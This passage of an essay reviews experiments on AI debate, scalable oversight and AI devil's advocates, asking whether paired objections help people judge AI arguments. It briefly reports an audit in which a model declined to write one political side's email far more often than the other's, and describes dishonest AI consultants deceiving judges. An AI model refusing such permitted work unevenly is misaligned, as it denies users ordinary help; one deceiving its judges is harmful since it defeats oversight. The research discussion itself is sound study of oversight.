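The debate results look better when measured by how well people told the right verdict from the wrong one. People accepted the case for the right verdict 84% of the time when they heard it alone and 70% of the time when an opponent answered it. For the wrong verdict, the figures were 63% and 30%. Opposition lowered acceptance of both, but of the wrong verdict by more than twice as much, so the gap between them grew from 21 points to 40. A general increase in skepticism cannot explain this improvement. With an adviser who was nearly always right, though, the harm from rejecting more right verdicts would still outweigh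 the benefit of rejecting more wrong ones.

### A newer experiment, and how far to trust it

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. Its 507 participants each judged a pair of opposing statements on a subject that few people know well, such as supersonic flight or mirror-image molecules. For example, some judged whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then concluded that they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

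One of the experiment's five groups read a debate, and another questioned a single consultant, who again argued for an assigned answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
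| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |

Accuracy showed a statistically significant improvement under debate (p = 0.028) and did not improve under consultancy. But the debate group started 10 points lower and finished only 9 points ahead. With groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and 92 people are too few to rule out guessing.

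The low starting point raises the possibility of regression to the mean. If people are partly guessing, a group that happens to guess badly the first time will tend to do better the second time, even if it has learned nothing in between. The experiment had no group that simply answered twice, which would have shown how large this effect was.

Indiscriminate switching seems to explain a fairly small part of the debate group's gain in accuracy. Of the 23 people who changed their answers, only 4 had started with the right one, and accuracy rose by 16 points. If people had switched regardless of whether they were right, about 9 or 10 of the 23 would have started with the right answer, and accuracy would have risen by about 4 points.

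Two other groups in the experiment read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant alone, but both groups started above 50%, so they weren't just recovering from an unluckily low first score. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After reading, 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a split that would very rarely occur by chance. Debate did seem to help, but 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16, and about two in five readers still ended up with the wrong answer.

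In both this experiment and the one on COVID-19, debate did better than a lone adviser because it misled fewer of the people who were already right. Here, debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong, and consultancy corrected 41%. But debate misled only 11% of those who started out right, while consultancy misled 44%. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, the two methods corrected almost the same share of wrong answers (43% for debate and 42% for consultancy), but debate changed 13% of right answers to wrong ones, and consultancy changed 36%. A paired objection might likewise help mostly by keeping an AI from talking readers out of true beliefs.

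The experiment was too small to show whether people learned anything they could use on other questions. Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether a crash in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group's final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

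People also grew more confident whether or not they became more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 under consultancy and from 58 to 68 under debate. A reader's feeling that an AI's argument helped is therefore poor evidence that it did.

The researchers also tested panels of AI judges, which a designer might use to rank objections or to decide whether a rebuttal succeeds. They gave each judge a correct or incorrect belief, had it read a debate and then let it discuss the answer with the others. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

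Wrong positions may therefore be more persuasive than right ones in uniform panels. The judges with wrong beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. In panels that mixed different companies' models and gave them different personas, the pattern reversed, and seven-judge panels gave up 11.1% of right minority answers and 27.8% of wrong ones. These results are a reason not to treat agreement among copies of one model as independent confirmation, though they don't show that people behave the same way.

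### Earlier debates about hidden texts

Most debate experiments come from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To imitate that gap in knowledge, researchers often let the debaters read a story and have someone who hasn't read it choose between two answers to a question about it.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates, mostly between members of New York University's debating team. The debaters could quote short passages from the story they were debating, and software verified the quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single consultant.

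Single consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, judges must have been correct about 88% of the time with the honest ones. Debate would then have beaten any consultant who was right less than about 86% of the time. Its advantage seems to come mainly from the text being hidden from judges. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate could quote it.

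When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges scored higher when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Better-prepared AI debaters did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model judged most persuasive. Human judges who hadn't read the story got 60% of the answers right unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. They did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript, which is encouraging for a system that only shows readers text. But these judges also had certified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater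 defending the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge couldn't find out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate reliably helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

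In these experiments, two-sided argument helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A reader of a philosophical argument can usually see the whole argument on the screen. An objection can still add something, such as a counterexample the reader hadn't thought of, but the experiments mostly measured the benefit of getting information that only the debaters had.

### One answer and one critique

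In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write a computer program or solve a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The judge always saw the whole problem and the whole answer. In some runs it also heard from a critic, a second copy of the strong model, which read the answer and decided for itself whether to agree or disagree.

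In three of five model pairings, the critic raised scores by 14 to 16 points compared with a judge given only the strong model's defence of its own answer. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, one of these gains shrank from 14 points to 7. In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones at about the same rate. This is close to the result a paired objection should aim for, and it avoids the serious drawback that Si and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that the critic was free to agree with the answer. A system that always opposes the answer has to argue against right answers too, and some of those objections will convince people. The critics in this experiment seldom invented faults in right answers,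 and most of their errors were approvals of wrong ones.

Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives one example of success and one of failure.

In the first, the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given number s. The proposed program assumed that this was possible whenever s was at least n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, which all worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the sizes always add up to at least 2n − 1, so three points need a total of at least 5 and a total of 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that case, confirmed it and rejected the program. Its earlier tests had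 covered only cases where the assumption held, and the objection gave it one where the assumption failed.

In the second example, a program worked for every number except zero, and the critic correctly identified the problem. The judge drew up a table of checks that included zero, but wrongly recorded that the program had a special rule for that case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

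This kind of failure was common in the unsuccessful pairings. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, as the judge started to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. Human readers could easily do the same, treating an objection as one more opinion to weigh.

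The experiment also offers evidence on whether the arguing AI should be allowed to reply. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first message agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals barely changed it. This supports the simpler format of one argument followed by one objection, at least for programs and puzzles.

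Five pairings is a small sample, and the successful ones used the more capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Programs and puzzles are also easier to check than philosophical claims. A patient reader can trace what a program does when its input is zero, but no comparable procedure settles whether having a child creates a commitment. Elasky and colleagues hope their result extends to less clear-cut subjects but say they haven't shown that it does.

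### What changes with one argument and one objection

In all the experiments with human judges described above, the two sides defended opposite answers to the same question and exactly one was right, so people who could tell which side was weaker had the answer. A paired objection targets an argument, so even a successful one, like the objection to the tea argument, may not settle whether the conclusion is true. Readers who treated the objection as one half of a debate would mistake its success for proof that the conclusion is false.

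These experiments also scored people on whether they reached the right answer, regardless of their reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about whether seeing both sides helps people judge the reasoning in an argument.

Judges in the debates also heard two advocates at similar length and had no reason to favour either. A paired objection accompanies an argument that the AI chose to make, so readers may take the argument as the AI's real view and the objection as a formality. Objections could therefore have less influence than the opposing advocates did in these experiments. They could also do less harm, since readers would still have a clue about which side the AI favours, which Si and colleagues' participants lost.

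The debates also differed in length, running for about three rounds, and the evidence conflicts on how much this matters. One critique was enough for the AI judges in the code and logic experiment, but Parrish and colleagues found no benefit to human readers from one or two rounds of argument.

None of these experiments showed human readers the same argument with a strong objection and with a weak one. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges chose the right answer more often when both debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that the quality of the arguments matters. Debate might have helped human readers because of what the opponent said, or because any sign of disagreement made them more careful. Only Si and colleagues included a group that read additional text without a second advocate. That group read Wikipedia paragraphs and did about as well as the group that read the case for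 and against.

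## Experiments with AI devil's advocates

In the debates, each AI defended its own answer. A devil's advocate only criticizes an answer that somebody else has proposed, which is closer to what a paired objection does. Several experiments suggest that an AI devil's advocate makes people less willing to accept whatever it attacks, but the evidence that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones is much weaker.

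### Assigned and sincere dissent

Using a devil's advocate is an old management technique for avoiding groupthink, in which people agree quickly because they want to get along. The management researcher Charles Schwenk wrote about the technique in 1984 and was still running experiments on it in the 1990s, including one that compared "carping" advocates with "objective" ones. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* and report that devil's advocates can lead groups to re-examine their plans more often and make better decisions, especially if the advocates ask open questions instead of stating opinions.

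In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, and found that sincere dissent prompted better thinking. Part of the reason may be that people argue less well for a position they don't hold. Chiang and colleagues suggest that role-players struggle to come up with creative and persuasive points for it. Role-players may also hold back because they worry about how the group will treat them afterwards.

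Listeners have a reason to take sincere dissent more seriously than assigned dissent. Suppose a colleague objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. When that colleague objects, the odds that the plan is bad triple, before anyone has considered the objection itself. If the colleague's job is to object to every plan, the fact that they objected doesn't change the odds, though the group can still learn from what they say.

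An AI has no friendships or promotion to lose, so Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could disagree more freely than a person playing devil's advocate. Whether a model believes anything is disputed, but designers can mostly avoid that question, because an objection is sincere enough for the reader's purposes if the model objects only when its own assessment goes against the argument. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment on programs and logic puzzles met this standard because they were free to agree. A model that must object to every argument doesn't meet it, but could come closer by also rating the strength of each objection.

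### A devil's advocate for groups with an AI adviser

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group started with three members, but some later lost one. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, past crimes and the current charge. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a chat, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority view became the group's decision. Every group judged eight defendants this way.

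RiskComp gave a verdict without reasons. The researchers built it from real court records but left out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes so that it would be unreliable for that group. In the group task, its verdicts were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants couldn't have learned this from their practice cases, which included no such defendants. RiskComp was right in 75% of those cases.

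In four of the five conditions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate, with a red skull as its icon. The researchers varied two things:

- **Interactivity.** A non-interactive advocate posted three critiques of under 20 words each at the start and then stayed silent. An interactive one read every message. If the message analysed the case and agreed with the view the advocate was there to oppose, the advocate questioned its reasoning.
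- **Target.** The advocate opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the prediction that most of the group had made before seeing it.

Some of the objections were good. One group read, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", and the model was indeed biased against them. But the advocates didn't have the right answers, so they objected to correct predictions as readily as mistaken ones.

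Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this advocate scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). Since a decision is either right or wrong, its standard deviation can't be much more than 0.5, so the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision per eight defendants. Even this gain may be due to chance, because Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with the control group on three outcomes and reported no correction for the twelve comparisons. If no advocate had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one comparison would reach p < 0.05 about 46% of the time.

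None of the advocates clearly reduced over-reliance. Groups followed RiskComp's wrong recommendations about as often with an advocate as without one. Over-reliance may have been lower with interactive advocates than with non-interactive ones, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.063).

Unexpectedly, under-reliance fell somewhat when the non-interactive advocate criticised RiskComp: groups became more likely to follow its correct recommendations (p = 0.062). The critiques may have led people to recheck the defendant's record, which then supported the recommendation. Alternatively, the advocate's three short questions may have made such a weak case that RiskComp looked better by comparison. The result may also be due to chance.

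The interactive advocate improved accuracy mostly for defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data. It did not reliably help with the defendants RiskComp was worst at, where groups most needed an objection. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how they had trained it. Without information about where an AI is weak, an advocate can only object in general terms.

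Advocates did better when they opposed RiskComp than when they opposed the majority, though this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.064). One explanation is that there were only two possible answers, so if most of the group had disagreed with RiskComp, an advocate that opposed the majority was in effect arguing for RiskComp. The same advocate could push a group away from the AI on one defendant and towards it on the next. Chiang and colleagues offer other explanations, including that GPT-3.5 wasn't persuasive enough to move a majority and that challenging people's own opinions made them less willing to talk.

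Participants reported similar workload (mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration) in all five conditions, even though groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. These groups were the most accurate but thought they had done worst. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control groups did (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41). Arguing more may be unpleasant even when it helps. If so, a developer who chose an objector based on users' preferences could discard the best one.

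People preferred the interactive advocates to the non-interactive ones, rating them as more collaborative and of higher quality. They lost patience when an advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

### A second model that disagrees

Unlike the group experiment, where the advocate had to disagree, *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) used a second model that had reached the opposite conclusion on its own. The 178 participants read 20 hotel reviews and judged whether each was real or fake. Half the reviews in the researchers' collection came from Tripadvisor. Paid writers wrote the other half after seeing only the hotel's name and website.

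All participants saw a simple model's verdict on each review. One group saw only that. A second group also saw the words in the review that had counted most towards the verdict. A third group saw these words too, followed by a different model's opposite verdict and the words that had counted towards it. The last group saw the first model's verdict with the words that model had counted for and against it.

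Participants followed the first model's wrong verdicts less often when they saw both models' cases than when they saw only the first model's (p < 0.001). Their accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy.

This is less encouraging than it sounds. The first model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews and right about 12. Let w be the fall in agreement with its wrong verdicts and r the fall in agreement with its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

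(8w − 12r) / 20.

If accuracy stayed exactly the same, r must have been two thirds of w. That means people also rejected more of the model's correct verdicts, which cancelled out the gain from rejecting more of its wrong ones.

The gain from agreeing less with wrong verdicts and the loss from agreeing less with right ones cancelled out because the researchers had chosen hard reviews. The model was right about 60% of these but about 87% of reviews in general. If people responded the same way on ordinary reviews, accuracy would change by 0.13w − 0.87r, where w and r are the drops in agreement with wrong and right verdicts. Since 0.4w equalled 0.6r on the hard reviews, that change is about −0.45w. A 20-point drop in agreement with wrong verdicts would therefore lower accuracy by about 9 points.

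Results from a separate group who judged the reviews with no AI help support this reading. This group got 61% right. Their agreement with the model, whose verdicts they never saw, was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw the model's verdicts and the words supporting them. People who also saw the dissenting model were close to the unaided group. The dissent seems to have cancelled the AI's influence and left people to their own judgment. This gives some protection against a persuasive AI, but people also lose the AI's help when it is right.

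The last group's results bear on the question of sincerity. People who saw words for and against from a single model relied more on its wrong verdicts than did people who saw two models disagree (p = 0.009). So opposing evidence seems to influence people more when it comes from an independent source. But only the disagreeing models gave people two opposite verdicts, and this alone might explain the difference.

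Nobody had told the second model to disagree, but it would have looked like an assigned opponent to participants. It disagreed 20 times out of 20 because the researchers had picked only reviews on which the models differed. They also show that a developer can easily create disagreement. For about 80% of reviews, they could reverse a model's verdict by briefly retraining it on that review alone, while keeping its overall accuracy near 88%. Disagreement from another good model is therefore weak evidence when someone has searched for a model that disagrees.

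### Objecting to the reader instead of the AI

A devil's advocate can also argue against the user's own opinion. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this role with two other roles for an AI. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person gave an answer, received help from an AI, and answered again.

As a Recommender, the AI gave its own answer and highlighted the words for and against it. As an Analyzer, it gave no answer but highlighted the words for and against every category, and marked the two most likely. As a Devil's Advocate, it highlighted only the words that counted against the user's answer and suggested an alternative, even when it agreed with the user.

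The researchers also varied the AI's accuracy and told participants what it was. At 90% accuracy, the Recommender led to more correct final answers than either of the other roles. At 65%, the Analyzer led to the most, although its lead was significant only over the Devil's Advocate. This fits the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, where a single adviser did better than two-sided argument once its accuracy reached about 60% to 70%.

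The Devil's Advocate role reduced over-reliance. People ended up with fewer of the AI's wrong answers than under the Recommender when the AI was weaker, and fewer than under the Analyzer when it was better. But the role increased under-reliance at both levels of accuracy, and it was never the best one for getting answers right.

This is largely because people got about 80% of the news items right without help in pilot tests, so roughly four in five of the advocate's objections attacked a correct answer. The advocate often opposed answers that matched the AI's own prediction, which a sincere critic would not do. Participants were reluctant to keep using the advocate regardless of the AI's accuracy. With the more accurate AI, they also found the advocate more mentally demanding than the Analyzer.

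A reader with a well-founded opinion about ethics could have the same experience with a chatbot that opposes everything. A paired objection avoids part of this problem because it is directed at the AI's argument, whatever the reader thinks. But it has the same problem if nearly all of the AI's arguments are sound.

### Critiques beside each suggestion

These early experiments used highlighted words and a language model that is several generations old, so they provide little evidence of how well a current model's objections would work. Later studies used better models but mostly measured something other than accuracy.

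*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested the format closest to a paired objection. Twenty-four people used an AI tool to shortlist either charities to fund or films for a family evening of bad movies. The tool suggested criteria for ranking the options. For half the participants, each suggestion came with a critique of up to two sentences, which the researchers call a provocation. For example, a suggestion to favour charities that asked for more money came with the warning that larger amounts might not mean greater impact.

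Participants thinking aloud often reacted to the critiques in useful ways. One had not considered that a charity might have no track record simply because it was new. Others changed how much weight they gave a criterion, or realised that they needed information the spreadsheet didn't contain. Even a critique that someone dismissed as irrelevant could help, because the person then had to work out what was relevant.

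Shortlists varied more between people who saw critiques than between people who didn't, but the difference was not significant for either charities or films. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity for charities was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without, and for films it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without. Participants took almost the same number of actions in the tool, 155 with critiques and 152 without.

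Two questionnaire results suggest that critiques may make people less wary of an AI. People who saw critiques were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08), and more likely to say that the system "provides security". Perhaps they took the critiques as a sign that someone had already done the checking. An AI that criticises itself may look more trustworthy, much as messages that answered objections looked more credible in O'Keefe's review. But Drosos and colleagues compared answers to more than 30 questions, so a few differences of this kind would turn up by chance.

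They also found signs of warning fatigue. One participant was used to ignoring "fluff" text and expected to ignore any critique that didn't suggest an action. Another already knew the subject well and said the critiques hadn't changed or improved their thinking. A paired objection that repeats what an informed reader already knows would probably not change that reader's thinking either.

### Questions instead of objections

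A milder approach is to ask the user questions. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) is a company that applies research on human behaviour to public policy. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through scenarios that tend to produce biased decisions. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a chatbot, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to send a message, but their chatbot asked questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" instead of giving answers.

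The questioning chatbot was not strictly a devil's advocate, since it had no particular claim to attack, but it is a useful comparison because it helped less than ordinary advice when that advice was good. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room became available for free. Without AI, people who had paid £300 for the hotel room were 29 percentage points more likely to keep it than people who had paid £30, though neither group could recover the money. Ordinary advice reduced this gap to 16 points. With the chatbot's questions, the gap was about 24 points, which was not clearly different from the gap without AI.

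The questions also did less harm than the advice when the advice was bad. In another scenario, an unattractive magazine subscription served as a decoy to make an expensive one look like a bargain. The ordinary chatbot recognised the decoy but still recommended the expensive subscription, increasing the decoy's effect by about 20 points. The questioning chatbot may have increased it by about 7 points.

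The trial also included the trolley problem, in which people decide whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Most people approve of switching a train onto a side track where it will kill one person, but not of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The questions narrowed the gap in approval between the two cases by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more people approved of pushing. BIT suggests that people noticed the similarity between the cases and became more consistent. Their judgments did not necessarily improve, however. As BIT notes, a follower of Kant would reject the comparison because pushing the man uses him as a means.

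A serious caveat to all these results is that only 65% of the people in the questioning group finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that several of the effects could shrink a great deal or reverse in the worst case. A safeguard that a third of people abandon also protects fewer readers than its results suggest. The extra time probably caused most of the dropout, since 30% of the people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot also left. Those who stayed showed no lasting benefit, as the groups did equally well on two similar scenarios without AI.

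### Groups with unequal power

Objections can affect what people are willing to say as well as what they believe. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to favour safe choices and the juniors to favour bold ones, and the juniors believed the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o challenged the group's emerging consensus every eight messages.

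Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied when the AI took part. The juniors' rating of the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 out of 7, and the seniors' from 5.72 to 6.19. One junior said they no longer felt like the only person with a different opinion. Any increase in how safe the juniors felt speaking up was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 96 people. In an added condition, the junior could privately send the AI an objection. The AI reworded the objection and posted it as its own, among others it had written itself. The aim was to protect juniors by hiding that anyone in the group disagreed.

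The private channel backfired. Juniors who could use it rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt more marginalised and less influential. Some watched the seniors dismiss their points, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

A member of the group believed these objections, so they were as sincere as any in this research. But the seniors saw only an AI performing its assigned role. Sincerity may therefore help only if the audience can see it, which is hard to arrange when the objector is an AI. The experiment can't confirm this, because only 12 juniors had the private channel and they also had to cope with its delays. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the same objection would have had more influence under the junior's name.

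The two papers' samples probably overlap, so the papers don't count as a success and a replication. The juniors' safety ratings with the AI's own objections have the same average (4.08) and spread (2.15) in both papers, and some of the same interview remarks appear in each. The tasks also had no right answer. In the 2026 experiment, about 80% of decisions went the seniors' way, so people who were happier with a decision had not necessarily changed it.

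### What the results support

| Study | Task | Sample | Target of the objection | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues | Spotting fake reviews | 178 people | The AI's verdict | People followed it less | No separate figure; people probably followed it less | No direct measure; trust in the AI fell |
| Chiang and colleagues | Predicting reoffending | 350 people in 120 groups | The AI's recommendation or the majority's view | No clear change | Possibly followed more, with one style | Lower ratings of self and teammates with the most accurate style |
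| Ma and colleagues | Sorting news | 140 people | The user's own answer | Less over-reliance | More under-reliance | Reluctance to keep using it |
| Drosos and colleagues | Making shortlists | 24 people | Each AI suggestion | No right answers | No right answers | Users mostly found critiques helpful |
| BIT | Scenarios that invite bias | 3,793 people, 750 with questions | The user's reasoning, through questions | The AI gave no answer | The AI gave no answer | 35% left before the end |
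| Lee and colleagues (2025) | Promotion and hiring | 48 people in 12 groups | The group's consensus | No right answers | No right answers | Rose |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Promotion and hiring | 96 people in 24 groups | The group's consensus | No right answers | No right answers | Rose for juniors, but fell if the AI relayed their views |

Only three of these studies could separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. In two of them, objections made people less likely to follow bad advice, but in at least one of those two, objections also made people reject more good advice. This looks more like people discounting AI advice in general than getting better at telling good advice from bad. Only Chiang and colleagues found any sign of a real gain in accuracy, and that result is fragile.

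The evidence somewhat favors aiming the objection at the AI's argument instead of the reader's opinion. Advocates that opposed RiskComp tended to do better than those that opposed the group, and the advocate that always opposed the user did poorly. Neither comparison is decisive, but both are consistent with how often each target was wrong. An objection helps most when its target is often wrong, and these AIs were often wrong about the cases the researchers chose, while people sorting news items were mostly right.

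Satisfaction with an AI objector seems to depend on whose side it takes. People disliked an AI that attacked their own answers, while juniors welcomed one that opposed their seniors. Readers may likewise enjoy an objection to an AI's argument if they already doubt the argument, and resent the objection if the argument has just convinced them. User ratings would then reflect readers' opinions more than the quality of the objections.

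Most of the samples are too small to settle any of this. Drosos and colleagues had 12 people in each condition, and Ma and colleagues had little more than 20. Chiang and colleagues had the largest experiment that measured accuracy, but each group counts as one observation, and no condition had more than 28 groups. At that size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 9 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain they reported, they would have needed about twice as many groups, or roughly 700 people.

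## Choosing when to show an objection and what to ask of the reader

A chatbot could attach an objection to every argument it writes or only to some. Objections protect readers when the AI is wrong but burden them when it is right, so the choice would be easy if anyone knew in advance which arguments were unsound.

### The case for objecting to everything

If a system shows objections to only some arguments, in practice a model will have to choose which ones. If the model could reliably recognise unsound arguments, the developer would hardly need objections, because the chatbot could leave those arguments out. The most damaging arguments are those whose flaws the model misses, and a selective system would show them without an objection. Showing an objection with every argument removes the need to choose.

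A reader who sees objections to only some of a chatbot's arguments may assume that the others have passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2020, when putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect.

A universal rule is also easy to audit. An outsider can collect 300 arguments from a chatbot and check that each comes with an objection. If they all do, the true rate of missing objections is very probably below 1%. Under a selective rule, a missing objection might be a mistake or a deliberate choice, so a developer could omit objections to conclusions it likes and no one could prove it.

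Small outside audits can reveal uneven treatment. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes sending several models pairs of requests that differed only in their political side. On one pair, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Anyone can check symmetry this way because the rule is the same for both sides, but a rule such as "add an objection where one is needed" is much harder to audit.

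### The case for choosing

The strongest reason to show objections selectively is that most arguments may be sound. If 95 of every 100 arguments are sound, then 95 of every 100 objections claiming to refute them are mistaken. A reader who notices this and starts skipping objections will also miss the five that matter. Participants in the experiment by Drosos and colleagues were already talking about critiques as something to skip after a single session.

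Suppose readers respond to objections as they did under Design A, the successful design in the earlier hypothetical test, and a detector flags 60% of unsound arguments and, by mistake, 20% of sound ones. The table shows the change in readers' mistakes per 100 arguments, compared with showing no objections.

| | 30 of 100 arguments unsound | 10 of 100 arguments unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to every argument | 4.8 fewer mistakes | 2.4 more mistakes |
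| Objection to flagged arguments only | 4.6 fewer mistakes | 0.7 fewer mistakes |

With an unreliable AI, the mediocre detector gains nothing. With a fairly reliable one, it turns a harmful feature into a slightly useful one. (The calculation ignores the implied truth effect, and it assumes that objections to flagged arguments work as well as objections in general.)

A rule that every argument must come with its strongest objection could also undermine corrections. Chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. But a correction is also an argument, and the strongest objection to it will often be the best available case for the conspiracy theory. Under the rule, the chatbot would have to present that case to someone who had just started to doubt the theory.

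The general name for this problem is false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably well supported when they aren't. Derek Koehler tested it in 2016 by telling people how many experts were on each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. The paired comments made people less able to tell questions on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had the numbers. Pairing an argument with an objection also gives each side one paragraph, and most readers won't know how many experts support each.

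### The Monty Hall problem

On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers to let the player switch to the remaining door. Should the player switch?

Yes, because switching wins two times in three. The first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the host has only one goat door left to open, so the other closed door hides the car.

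This argument is short and sound, but many people reject it. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong.

If a chatbot explains why the player should switch and has to add an objection, the obvious one is "Two doors remain, so it's fifty-fifty." It is short and matches what nearly everyone thinks at first. A reader who was beginning to accept the argument now has a plausible-sounding reason to return to that first thought.

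Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy readers lose in this case, but two experiments suggest a rough figure. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, adding the opposing case when the AI was right lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. A similar drop here would leave 14 more readers in every hundred with the wrong answer, and objections that appeal to gut feeling, like this one, could easily cause a larger drop.

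The odd thing is that "fifty-fifty" is the right answer to a slightly different problem. Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. There are two ways this can come about:

- The first pick was right (probability 1/3), so the host was bound to reveal a goat.
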